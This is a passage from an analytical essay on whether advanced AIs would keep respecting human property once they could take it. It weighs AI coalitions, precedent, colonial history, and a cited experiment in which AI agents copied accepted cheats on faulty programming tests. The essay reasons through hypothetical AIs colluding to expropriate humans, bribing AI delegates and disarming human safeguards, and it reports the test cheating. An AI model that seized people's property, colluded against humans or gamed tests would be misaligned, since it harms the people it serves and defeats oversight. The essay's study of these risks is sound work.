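Two cases from 2026 show how far operators will go. In one, an attacker spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos family, and used them to pass a vote that gave the attacker control of two applications holding $9.5 million. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the operators of the connected Cosmos Hub paused it for about 24 hours and moved some 1.73 million tokens out of the attacker's wallet.

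In the other case, the operators of Cronos erased nearly two hours of its history to undo a theft of $120.4 million. This also erased every unrelated transaction from that period, and they still couldn't recover $9.19 million that the thief had already moved to other blockchains.

Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum are harder to rewind because thousands of independent operators would have to act together. That protection depends on coordination being difficult. If AIs ran the ledger and could coordinate as well as the substitution argument assumes, a majority of them could rewrite anyone's balance at will. To prevent this, they would need a further agreement on when a rewrite was legitimate, and a way to enforce it.

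### Who owned what to begin with

A contract can transfer property, but it can't establish who first owned it. In the running example, A "holds" 60 units. A might have bought its chips under human law from a company that still owed money for them. A and B can agree to recognise each other's holdings, but if C's maker had lent that company the money, C might claim that 20 of A's units were rightfully C's, and the agreement between A and B would not refute C's claim.

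One solution is for all the AIs to accept that each owns whatever it holds on a certain date. If that date is in the future, each AI has a reason to grab as much as it can before then. A past date avoids this, but the AIs then need records they trust of who held what. The obvious candidates are the land registries, company accounts and ledgers that humans already keep. The AIs could copy the entries that favoured them and drop the rest, but they would have to agree on which ones to drop.

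AIs would also need a rule for things that nobody owns yet, such as an asteroid. A and B could agree to split one between them, but the agreement would do little for them if C, which had never accepted it, got there first.

### How diamond dealers stayed out of court

Courts also fill gaps in agreements and settle disputes about facts. Smart contracts do both badly, but a private group can do better. Bernstein (1992) found this in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, a study of diamond dealers in New York. The dealers agreed to sales worth large sums with a handshake and the Yiddish words "mazel u'broche", and hardly ever sued each other.

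About 2,000 of them belonged to the Diamond Dealers Club, a trading club with its own system for settling disputes.

1. On joining, every member signed an agreement to bring all diamond disputes with other members to the club and not to the courts.
2. The club received about 150 complaints a year. It required the two sides to try to reach a settlement first, and an estimated 85 percent did.
3. If they failed, a panel of fellow dealers heard the case and ruled within ten days. The panel relied mostly on trade custom and didn't have to give reasons.
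4. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the whole matter secret. If the loser hadn't paid within ten working days, the club hung the loser's photograph in its clubroom and notified diamond exchanges around the world.

That photograph could put a dealer out of business, because dealers bought on credit and chose their partners by reputation. Bernstein describes a good reputation as a kind of bond that a dealer forfeits by cheating. This bond works like the deposit in a smart contract, except that the dealer doesn't have to lock up any money.

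The bond is worth only as much as the dealer's future trade. A dealer who expects to earn another $1 million before retiring might run off with a stone worth $2 million. Bernstein notes that the largest stones usually went to public auction, partly to avoid this temptation. An AI that could take all of B's factories at once would face a similar temptation, and B couldn't avoid the problem by sending its factories to auction.

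The arbitrators could deal with situations that no rule covered. In one case, a dealer sold a stone without disclosing a new treatment that hid its flaws. The panel cancelled the sale but imposed only a very small fine, because the treatment was so new that a careful dealer might not have known to ask about it. By the time the case ended, every dealer knew about the treatment, and the arbitrators intended to fine the next offender heavily. That judgment would have been very hard to write into code beforehand.

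New York courts still backed the club. They held members to their agreement to arbitrate and could turn the panel's decision into a court judgment. Winners rarely asked for a judgment, and Bernstein concluded that dealers feared for their reputations much more than they feared the courts. But after an expelled member, Martin Rapaport, sued the club, it waited for a court to approve the panel's decision before expelling anyone.

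Dealers needed the law most when outsiders were involved. A dealer often lent a diamond to another dealer who hoped to find a buyer. By trade custom, the lender still owned it. But if the borrower went bankrupt, the borrower's bank might claim the diamond. The club could punish a borrower for breaking a promise, but it couldn't make the bank return the diamond, because the bank had never agreed to follow trade custom. Courts generally wouldn't order its return either. To be safe, the lender had to draw up a formal document that met state law and file a public notice.

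The diamond dealers' private system couldn't do much about burglars, since the threat of having their photograph posted in the clubroom wouldn't deter them. Bernstein mentions that many dealers kept quiet about their most valuable stones for security reasons. She studied contracts between dealers, so her research doesn't show how the trade would have fared without police.

AIs might copy one of the club's rules, which required a member who introduced an out-of-town dealer to guarantee any debts the visitor incurred on the premises. A and B could similarly make any member of their treaty who built a new AI liable for what it did. That would give members a reason to build carefully, but it wouldn't help against an AI that an outsider built in secret.

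Private systems like this can also decay. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* describes how diamond dealers have come to trust each other less in recent years and, as a result, have lost confidence in the trade's arbitration.

### Whether AIs would need general rules

AIs might not need what the human diamond dealers needed. In his Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, the Toronto professor Vincent Chiao (2024) argued that the value of governing people by law depends on general facts about them. People can remember and process only so much information. They are prone to bias and favouritism, and large numbers of them find it hard to coordinate spontaneously. General rules help them work around these limits. Agents without these limits would have less reason to value the rule of law, and its value might decline as other technologies took over its functions.

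For example, a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is too low for some drivers and too high for others, but it is easy to remember and check. An AI that could calculate a safe speed for every car at every moment wouldn't need it. Similarly, A and B might settle each dispute on its merits without written rules. This is a strong reason to doubt that AIs would keep human law in anything like its present form.

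Being free of the limits Chiao describes is a weaker reason to think AIs could do without enforcement. Two AIs with perfect memories can still want the same power plant. Fearon's commitment problem can arise even with complete information, so it doesn't come from those limits. An AI might also be free of human prejudices and still favour itself when judging its own case. Better coordination would help A and B, but C would have to be willing to coordinate with them.

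Rules also let weaker parties predict how stronger ones will treat them. A promise that A will judge each case on its merits won't do much to reassure C when C is deciding whether to join the treaty, especially if C can't follow A's reasoning. The diamond trade provides some evidence for this. Its arbitrators were experts who decided hard cases individually, and many dealers complained that the results were unpredictable. As the trade spread to new countries and grew less close-knit, younger officials pushed for published principles and uniform decisions, partly because dealers had less in common. AIs from rival companies might have even less in common than the dealers did.

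### AIs as users of law

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts themselves. He imagines a founder who hands most of a new company's work to AI agents. One of them buys market data, and when the seller doesn't deliver, it demands a refund or sues. Today it couldn't bring the case itself, because AIs are not legal persons and have no standing in court. Kolt suggests it might hire a human to help, since several websites already let AIs hire people.

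Kolt and Chiao could both be right, but about different periods. In Kolt's example, courts already exist and the agents work for a human founder. Those agents would go to court because a court can make the seller pay. The example doesn't show whether AIs would still go to court if they were strong enough to enforce their own deals.

Kolt also expects AIs to write, interpret and enforce the law. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and some American judges have used it for research and to help draft opinions. Kolt warns that an AI that influences the rules might relax those that apply to itself, for instance by making it easier for AIs to trade in cryptocurrency. The law might also change faster than people could learn it, depend on reasoning they couldn't follow, or demand precautions that no human could take. In his view, rules that adapt in real time and are neither general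 nor public would no longer be law, and anyone who governed by them would be exercising arbitrary power. This is a good reason for humans to be wary of the case-by-case judgment that Chiao thinks AIs could make possible.

Even if AIs depended heavily on courts, humans could still lose the courts' protection. Two AIs, A and B, might need a court to defend their property against a third party, C, and the same court might still list a human, H, as the owner of 10 units. But if A claimed those units and gave H one day to answer 10,000 pages of legal argument, H would probably lose them.

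## Whether taking human property would unsettle the AIs' own agreements

Suppose A and B can protect their property from each other and from newcomers, and H can't stop them from taking H's 10 units. A and B might still hold back if robbing H would make their own property less safe. The fifth premise of the substitution argument is that robbing H would not have this effect.

Whether that is true depends largely on how AIs judge one another. If AI B predicts what AI A will do from A's past behavior, B has reason to worry when A robs someone. If B can check what A intends, or A has bound itself so that it can't rob B, A's record matters less. Assadi accepts this, and claims only that property rights will restrain AIs that still "rely on predicting each other's future behavior from past behavior". Assadi expects AIs to keep doing so because they won't be able to verify one another well enough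 to stop.

### What a robbery would tell B

Suppose B isn't sure what kind of AI A is. A might be lawful and never rob anyone, clannish and rob humans but never other AIs, or predatory and rob anyone it can. These percentages are invented, but they show how B's opinion of A should change.

| | Lawful | Clannish | Predatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robbery | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After A robs H | 0% | 75% | 25% |
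| After A robs H and then passes an inspection | 0% | 98.4% | 1.6% |

The robbery shows that A is not lawful, so the chance that it is predatory rises from 10 to 25 percent. B then inspects A's mind. In this example, every clannish AI passes the inspection and so does one predatory AI in 20, so if A passes, the chance that it is predatory falls to 1.6 percent. That is still nearly three times the roughly 0.6 percent chance if A had passed without robbing anyone, but it is small.

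Even an inspection that makes mistakes can therefore make A's record matter much less. Binding agreements could do the same without any inspection, since even a predatory A can't rob B if it has no way to break the agreement. No known method comes close to this for large neural networks, so Assadi's doubts are reasonable for now.

### When robbery would pay

How much protection is enough depends on how much A would gain. Suppose A and B divide H's 10 units as 6 and 4, which raises A's holdings from 60 to 66. Let *q* be the extra chance that the robbery later leads to A losing all 66, perhaps because other AIs decide they can take A's property too. Ignoring the cost of carrying out the robbery, A can expect to gain from it only if *q* is below 6/66, or about 9 percent.

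| *q* | A's gain from robbing H | A's expected later loss | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 13.2 | −7.2 |
| 9.1% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2% | 6 | 1.3 | +4.7 |

If *q* is 20 percent when AIs rely on one another's records, A does better to leave H alone. If binding agreements cut *q* to 2 percent, A does better to rob H, even though the agreements would still fail one time in 50.

A cautious AI would require a lower risk before committing the robbery. If A's utility is the square root of what it owns, so that each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before, the robbery raises its expected utility only when *q* is below about 4.7 percent.

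Damage to the wider economy could also deter A. With *q* at 2 percent, A can expect to have 64.7 units after the robbery. If frightened AIs then invest less and everything A owns loses more than 7 percent of its value, A ends up with less than the 60 units it started with. The loss could also come slowly. If A's property grows by 4.5 percent a year after the robbery instead of 5 percent, A would be richer than it would otherwise have been for about 16 years and poorer from then on, which an impatient AI might accept.

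A pact between A and B does not prevent this kind of damage. Because of the pact, B may believe its factories are safe, but thousands of smaller AIs outside it might still cut back on investment, which would leave A and B with less to buy.

### If humans own most things

Robbery becomes more tempting as the human share of property grows. If A and B divide the proceeds in proportion to what they own, robbing H benefits them on average as long as the risk of losing everything afterwards is lower than H's share of all property. In the example, that share is 10 units out of 110, or 9.1 percent. If H owned 900 units and the AIs still owned 100 between them, robbing H would multiply each AI's property by ten, and each AI would gain on average even with an 89 percent chance of losing everything afterwards.

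This supports a point in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where Yudkowsky and Soares say they think AIs would strongly prefer property rights for AIs alone to an arrangement under which slow, unintelligent humans own almost everything. Humans do own almost everything today, but in the AXRP interview, Assadi predicts that AIs will come to own most property anyway, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. If so, the most dangerous time would be after AIs become strong enough to rob humans but before they grow rich by working.

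*dos capital*, a critical essay about the future of wealth, questions whether property rights would hold at the scale of whole galaxies. This arithmetic considers only the share owned, but the cost of a robbery may not grow in step with the proceeds, so owning a tenth of a galaxy may be more dangerous than owning a tenth of a village. A plot that costs 7 units to organise isn't worthwhile if it yields 6 units, but it is if it yields 6 million.

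### Hens and eggs

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that takes human property to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen, which implies that robbing humans wouldn't damage the AI's reputation at all. They see no contradiction in AIs violating humans' property rights while respecting those of other AIs.

The comparison to a farmer taking eggs assumes that B never thought A might be lawful. If B starts out thinking there is a 90 percent chance that A is clannish and a 10 percent chance that it is predatory, those chances don't change when A robs H, because both kinds of AI would do it. Likewise, taking eggs doesn't show whether a farmer is honest, because honest and dishonest farmers both take them.

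The comparison is therefore convincing only if AIs already regard human property as free for the taking. AIs that had spent decades buying from humans, borrowing from them and holding shares in the same companies might not see it that way. AIs might also own some property jointly with humans, and if another AI took that property, the AI co-owners would have a complaint of their own.

A farmer also has a reason to keep the hen alive and fed that doesn't depend on other farmers. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI that doesn't care about humans and is too strong for them to punish. If humans can move to a rival AI's territory, an AI that takes too much will drive them away. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI will still take only part of what they make, because taking everything would leave it less to take later. Even an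 AI with no long-term stake may have to pay humans in advance, if they would otherwise refuse to produce more than they need to survive.

But an AI in Thompson's model spares humans largely because of what they will produce. A retired H produces nothing, so the AI would lack its main reason to spare H.

Filan raised a harder case with Assadi in the AXRP interview. People kill pigs to eat them, although pigs don't want to die. If fear of setting a bad precedent restrained the strong, people ought to worry that stronger AIs will treat them the same way. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect any rule against killing themselves. He added that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas every AI will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk, who have thought about it, are more often vegetarian than other people but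 mostly still eat meat.

That counts against the idea that AIs will spare the weak just because they can imagine being weak themselves. But one person who gives up bacon has almost no effect on what AIs will do decades later. A's robbery of H could change what B does next week, so A would have a much stronger reason to care about the precedent.

### Where AIs would draw the line

Everyone can see that the hen is outside the law and the farmer's children are not. Grace thinks a boundary this clear makes a robbery look like a special case and also makes it easier for conspirators to find each other. If everybody expects all AIs to side against humans, an AI can join in without approaching others in secret and with less fear of punishment.

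Grace therefore thinks humans would be safer among a wide variety of AIs, including mixtures of human and machine, with plenty of trade and friendship between humans and AIs. A and B might then find it hard to say who counted as human. If one of H's companies had an AI manager that owned a fifth of the shares, seizing the company would also rob an AI.

Assadi agrees that the property-security argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another arrangement, such as property rights for AIs alone. But Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans just because the boundary between the two groups is a natural one. Most natural boundaries don't lead to wars, and coalitions that mix AIs and humans seem as likely as coalitions of AIs alone. Assadi thinks denying AIs legal rights would do more to unite them. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres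 of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

Assadi cites Martin Niemöller as evidence that such lines move. Niemöller was the Lutheran pastor known for a poem in which "they" come for other people first. He supported Hitler at first and didn't object to discrimination against Jews, but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of recent Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. He had been wrong about where the persecution would stop. However, the Nazis had ideological reasons to extend it, and AIs that only wanted H's 10 units might have no such reasons.

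### The fear of becoming obsolete

B may worry more that A will one day stop counting B as a member of its group than that A is secretly predatory. Assadi's argument in the AXRP interview starts from a world with humans and three grades of AI, which could be called basic, middling and advanced. If the advanced AIs rob humans because humans are the least capable group, the basic AIs will notice that they are now the least capable group.

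Filan replied that the AIs could choose whom to rob by whether they were useful. The AIs would lose nothing by robbing humans, who would do no work, but robbing basic AIs would be a mistake because they would still do some. A basic AI that understood this would have no reason to fear being robbed.

Assadi answered that basic AIs won't be useful forever. As AI improves, they will eventually do nothing worth paying for but still own what they have saved, which is the position humans would be in. So a rule that lets the productive rob the unproductive is bad for anyone who expects to stop working.

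Whether this fear would deter B depends on how much B cares about the distant future. Suppose B expects to be obsolete in 30 years and thinks that robbing H would create a 50 percent chance of other AIs robbing B then. If B counts a loss 30 years away as a quarter of the same loss today, the threat is as bad as a 12.5 percent chance of losing everything now. That is above the 9 percent threshold, so B should spare H. If B counts the distant loss as only a twentieth, the threat is as bad as a 2.5 percent chance, and B should take the 4 units.

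The argument faces two further difficulties. The first, which Assadi raised, is that engineers might upgrade old AIs instead of replacing them. Assadi asked why humans couldn't then be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be much easier to upgrade, because their makers could design them for it and keep records of how they trained them, while human brains didn't evolve to be upgraded. Upgrading humans would help them stay useful, but it wouldn't really remove the difficulty, because an AI that could always be upgraded would still have little reason to fear obsolescence.

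Filan raised the other difficulty, that progress might end. Suppose every AI knew that the tenth generation would be the last. It would have no successors to fear, so it could safely rob the ninth. The ninth would expect this whatever it did, so it would have no reason to spare the eighth, and so on back to humans. The restraint survives only if AIs always think there is a fair chance of another generation. Assadi thinks there may always be one, because fashions and ways of running companies would keep changing even if science were finished, and different AIs would suit them.

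A and B could try to remove the fear with a treaty that lets every member keep its property for life, whether or not it still works. B could then rob H without worrying about its own old age, as long as the treaty held. But the AIs most likely to rob an obsolete B don't exist yet, so B can't inspect their minds and they haven't signed the treaty. To be safe from them, B has to rely either on an enforcer strong enough to restrain every future AI or on a general custom of leaving old owners alone, and robbing H would weaken that custom. This seems to be the best reason to think that precedent would still matter among AIs that could verify one another perfectly.

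### Strikes by weaker AIs

Even if some AIs were sure that nobody would ever replace them, Assadi thinks they would have to consider how weaker AIs would react. In an example Filan worked through with Assadi, the best AIs do 60 percent of the world's work, weaker ones do 40 percent, and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages.

Even a small rise in wages could make the robbery unprofitable. If A spends 30 units a year on the work of weaker AIs and has to pay them 5 percent more, it loses 1.5 units a year. After four years, it has lost the 6 units it took from H.

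Filan pointed out that the best AIs, unlike human conquerors, could destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to break than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own machines. Small AIs might also remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the best AIs would have to rebuild the ones they had destroyed. Filan thought that owners would protect valuable computers better, and the two did not settle the question.

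A strike also requires the weaker AIs to act together. That would be easiest if they already expected one another to resist robbery, whoever the victim was, and general law consists largely of that expectation.

### What colonial conquests suggest

Stronger societies have often robbed weaker ones. The LessWrong forum post *on owning galaxies* asks why the Spanish would not have taken the Aztecs' gold when they had the power to.

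Assadi replies that conquerors rarely take everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The rulers of Hyderabad in India kept their lands and titles under the British and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. Assadi also describes an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese rather than kill them and turn their land into pasture.

These examples show that total expropriation is uncommon, but not that fear of setting a precedent prevented it. The Mongols spared people who would pay taxes, and Assadi says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run. Both conquerors acted like the AI in Thompson's model, which spares people who are useful to it.

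The removal of the Cherokees is more relevant because it broke existing agreements. President Jefferson's policy was to persuade Native Americans to take up modern farming. Assadi explains that they would then have needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could have acquired the rest through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees did adopt modern farming and a system of government much like the American one. But settlers kept invading their land, and in the 1830s the government under President Jackson and his successor took it and sent them to what is now Oklahoma.

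Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Tribes further west learned that the United States broke its treaties, so they had less reason to negotiate and more reason to fight, which made later wars worse. The precedent did harm the United States, but the people who lost trust were other Native Americans, while white Georgians continued to trust one another. Georgia gave them Cherokee land by lottery, and the winners held it under the same law as their other property. If AIs reacted in the same way, robbing H would alarm other humans and leave A's agreement with B intact.

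European powers in Africa managed something similar. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Britain, France and Germany then took much of the continent without going to war with one another until 1914. Their agreements didn't last, and the winners of that war took Germany's colonies. But it would be hard to argue that they distrusted one another because they had robbed Africans.

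Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which settlers benefited from total expropriation. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had gradually lost many skills. Assadi argues that AIs and humans would be different. In Tasmania, the gap in ability was already enormous when the settlers arrived, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. AIs may eventually be that far ahead of humans too, but Assadi expects the two to have lived under the same property law for a long time by then.

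The Cherokees' experience is a warning against relying too much on this. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted many of its institutions, but they still lost their land. Assadi blames Jackson's racism and the government's failure to police the settlers. AIs might not share that hatred, but Assadi accepts that some could develop their own nationalist ideologies.

Assadi also thinks Jefferson's plan, which would have left the Cherokees perhaps a tenth of their land, was economically rational, though not necessarily just. Rational AIs could similarly leave H with 1 unit out of 10, call it a sale, and avoid the alarm that open robbery would cause. A tax could have the same effect. If H's property grew by 3 percent a year and the AIs taxed it at 5 percent, H would lose half of it in about 34 years. But a general tax would also ruin obsolete AIs living on their savings, so those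 AIs would have reason to oppose it.

### One breach leading to another

Filan drew a different lesson from the Cherokees, that property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. If each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of trying to rob humans, even irrationally, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent AIs tries. With 1,000, the chance is over 99 percent. After the first success, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, which would mean enforcing a law that protects humans.

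Experiments with current AIs give some evidence of how breaches spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its code contained a wrong answer. The agent could be honest, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer in order to pass.

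Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat if it had been approved. In one experiment, 96 percent copied a cheat that the system had accepted, and 68 percent did so after a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record showed that it had been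 accepted.

Vaid then tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem that came with no record of anyone else's work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't.

Vaid's results give some support to the fear that one breach would lead to others. If A and B robbed H openly and kept the proceeds, every other AI would see that the strongest AIs had accepted a breach. The results suggest that many would follow, and that some might break rules in situations where nobody had set an example.

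But the cheating didn't always spread so far. When a fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 percent against 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

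The new problem also had the same rule and the same kind of faulty test as the old one. An agent that cheats on one faulty test and then another is like an AI that robs one human and then another. The fifth premise is about whether that AI would go on to rob another AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect it would not do. The agents also had no property to lose, and their cheating took nothing from their teammates. Some may have just copied code that worked, without drawing any conclusion about what was allowed.

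Vaid measured whether agents imitated a cheat but did not measure whether they trusted the cheater less. Researchers could test this more directly by letting one agent take something from an outsider, then checking whether its partners asked for larger deposits or refused to deal with it. They could repeat the test with partners that could read the agent's code, to find out how much the agent's record still mattered.

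## Whether humans could be parties to the AIs' agreements

The fourth premise of the substitution argument is that humans are not parties to the device that protects the AIs' property. Humans might be left out because they can't use the device, or because the AIs gain nothing by letting them in.

### What a person can do with each device

| Device | What H can do | What H can't do |
|---|---|---|
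| Smart contract | Hold a key, lock up money, collect A's deposit | Find every flaw in the code that A could find |
| Proof of a calculation | Check it on an ordinary computer | Be sure, without help, that A has proved the right thing |
| Programs that read each other | Submit a program that controls H's money | Show A the code of H's own mind |
| Jointly built successor | Contribute property and ask for a share | Judge whether the design is honest |
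| Treaty with an enforcer | Appear in the treaty as an owner | Inspect the enforcer |

Open ledgers and proofs that take little computation solve much of the first two rows. The third row is less of a problem than it looks, because players in a program game only have to submit programs and don't have to be programs themselves. H could put 10 units under the control of a 20-line program that pays A only if A's program pays H. A could read this program at a glance and understand it far more easily than its own neural network. The program wouldn't show what H might do with anything else, but A can't yet prove what it would do outside the agreement either.

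A also has little need to read H's mind, because H can't do A much harm. B wants to read A's mind because A could destroy B. H needs assurance about A too, but is much less able than B to get it.

Yudkowsky's claim that humans can't join such schemes is strongest for a jointly built successor. Human welfare would be hard to specify as the successor's goal, so H could ask for a simpler rule, such as that whoever holds a certain key keeps 10 units. That rule is easy to write down, but H couldn't tell whether the finished successor would follow it. The successor might also follow the rule literally while buying up all the electricity that H's machines need.

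### Hiring an AI to negotiate

H could hire an AI delegate, D, to read the code, inspect the successor and bargain with A and B. D would have to be nearly as capable as A and B, or they could fool it. H would also have to trust D. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans rely on an AI checker, and the designer wins it over by promising it half the universe.

H can't solve this by paying D well. If D's help would let A and B take all of H's 10 units, they can offer D almost 10, so H would have to give D everything to be sure of outbidding them. D would have more to lose if it served a thousand people and expected years of fees from them, but A and B could then bribe D to betray all thousand at once. H could also hire three delegates and compare their reports, but that works only if the three don't collude, and the substitution argument assumes that AIs are very good at cooperating with one another.

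An AI that really wanted H to do well would refuse the bribe. Engineers may not be able to build such an AI reliably, but using a delegate makes the task easier, because H would need only one trustworthy AI and a way to recognise it, and the other powerful AIs would not all have to be trustworthy.

A would also want to know that H will stand by whatever D agrees to. If H can overrule D, D's promises are no more reliable than H's own. If H can't, H has given up control of the property to D.

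### Being predictable instead of readable

A human might not need to show an AI any code if the AI could predict the human well enough. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said humans could take part in cooperation based on simulation, because AIs could emulate human brains or train a model on human data.

The model wouldn't have to be very accurate. Suppose A and H play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and A cooperates if its model predicts that H will and defects otherwise. If the model is right with probability *r*, H earns 2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1 on average by cooperating, and 3(1 − *r*) by defecting. H does better by cooperating if *r* is above two thirds.

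However, A may predict that H will cooperate and still defect, which would earn it 3, and H cannot model A well enough to predict this. A would have to bind itself, for instance by handing its move to a short program that H can check.

If A had a full brain emulation of H, meaning a computer model detailed enough to think as H does, A could run it through a thousand situations, just as it could a copy of B. Filan thought simulating AIs would still be much cheaper. Assadi replied that this might be a reason not to employ humans, but was not enough reason to deny them property rights, because so much capital would be at risk.

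Filan also suspected that AIs might invent a way of coordinating that humans couldn't conceive of, as ants can't conceive of wages. Filan couldn't say what it would be, because it was by definition beyond human understanding. Assadi thought that coordination might improve only by degrees, and that humans might be enhanced to keep up. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might invest in enhancements such as brain implants if these made people more useful to trade with. But the enhancements would have to arrive before the AIs settled their agreements, and people who weren't enhanced would still need somebody else to protect them.

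### Amazon and the ice-cream seller

Assadi's best argument is that people don't need to understand the most advanced forms of coordination to be safe from those who use them. A man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structures, software and ways of monitoring its workers, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. In Assadi's view, each party gets the property rights it can understand, and simple ones are enough to protect the seller's stock.

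But Amazon and the seller are subject to the same law. The police who would stop Amazon from robbing the seller also stop thieves from robbing Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon has no cheaper way to protect them. Assadi partly concedes this by adding the condition that both parties "originated in the same system of property rights". The example shows that a much less capable party can be safe while the stronger one still depends on the shared system, but it can't show what Amazon would do if it could guard its warehouses without that system.

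The East India Company may be a closer comparison. It had its own army, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, where it had once been one merchant among others.

### What humans could offer or withhold

Even if humans can join an agreement between AIs, the AIs need a reason to let them. When parties merge their goals, each party's share depends on what it could expect to get by fighting. Humans could expect to get almost nothing, so their share would be almost nothing too, unless they had something the AIs wanted or feared.

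Humans begin with nearly all the land, power stations and chips. Suppose A would take five years to build a factory, and a factory would earn it 1 unit a year. A would pay H up to 5 units to lease one while it built its own, but nothing after that. Salib and Goldstein likewise expect trade in resources alone to keep the peace only until the resources have been transferred. H would have to use those five years to gain something lasting, such as a place in the AIs' treaty. This brings back the commitment problem, because A would no longer need H afterwards and could drop H from the treaty unless B or an enforcer objected.

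Humans could also threaten to do damage. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power. This would hurt AIs much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The system wouldn't have to be reliable to deter AIs. If A and B stood to gain 10 units by robbing H, a one-in-four chance of losing more than 40 would be enough.

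But the system would also threaten A and B in peacetime. If it had a 1 percent chance each year of destroying 40 units by mistake, they would lose an average of 0.4 units a year. Over 25 years, their expected losses would equal everything H owns. A and B would have good reason to disarm the system, and they might be able to. Assadi isn't at all optimistic about what would happen to humans who carried out a campaign of terrorism against AIs.

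Mixed ownership is a gentler kind of protection. Assadi suggests that a company might keep a share in each AI it creates, so that the AI owes the company part of its wages. AIs could also own shares in companies that belong mostly to humans. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

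Shares are easy to separate by owner, though. During the First World War, the United States seized Germans' shares in American companies and left other shareholders' shares alone. A and B could do the same to every human shareholder.

Debts to AIs would give the lenders more reason to defend humans. Suppose an AI, C, has lent H 6 units, secured on H's 10 units of property. If A and B seize the property, C loses its security, so C has a reason to defend H. But A and B could pay C the 6 units and keep the other 4. To make robbery pointless, humans would have to owe AIs nearly as much as they owned, which would leave them little to protect.

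### Rights to make contracts, own property and sue

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, so that AIs benefit from staying inside general law. In the basic version of their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
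| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking pays more whatever the other side does, so both attack.

Whether a law against deleting AIs would be enough to prevent a fight depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose that, under such a law, humans exploit AIs for a payoff of 3,500 and leave them 1,500. AIs would prefer that to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to leave AIs more than 1,000 of it to keep them from fighting. That would give humans less than 3,000, so they would do better to ignore the AIs, and the AIs would then attack.

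Trade works better in the model because it adds to what the two sides have. Each trade brings each side 3, and they can trade again the next day, whereas they can fight only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

That total counts every trade equally. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players cared less about the future, they would generally just need more trades, but this is true only if the players are fairly patient. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less to an AI than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, and the AI should attack. For trading to be the better choice, the loss of value has to be less than 0.06 percent per trade, or about 20 percent a year with one trade a day. Many AIs might be patient enough for that, but perhaps not one that expected a newer model to replace it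 next year.

Each side also has to expect the other to keep the peace. Suppose each side must choose now between trading and attacking, and peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each in total. AIs should trade only if they think the chance of a human attack is below 50 percent. If trade is worth 5,100, that chance has to be below about 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early, before AIs can fight, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

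### When the peace would fail

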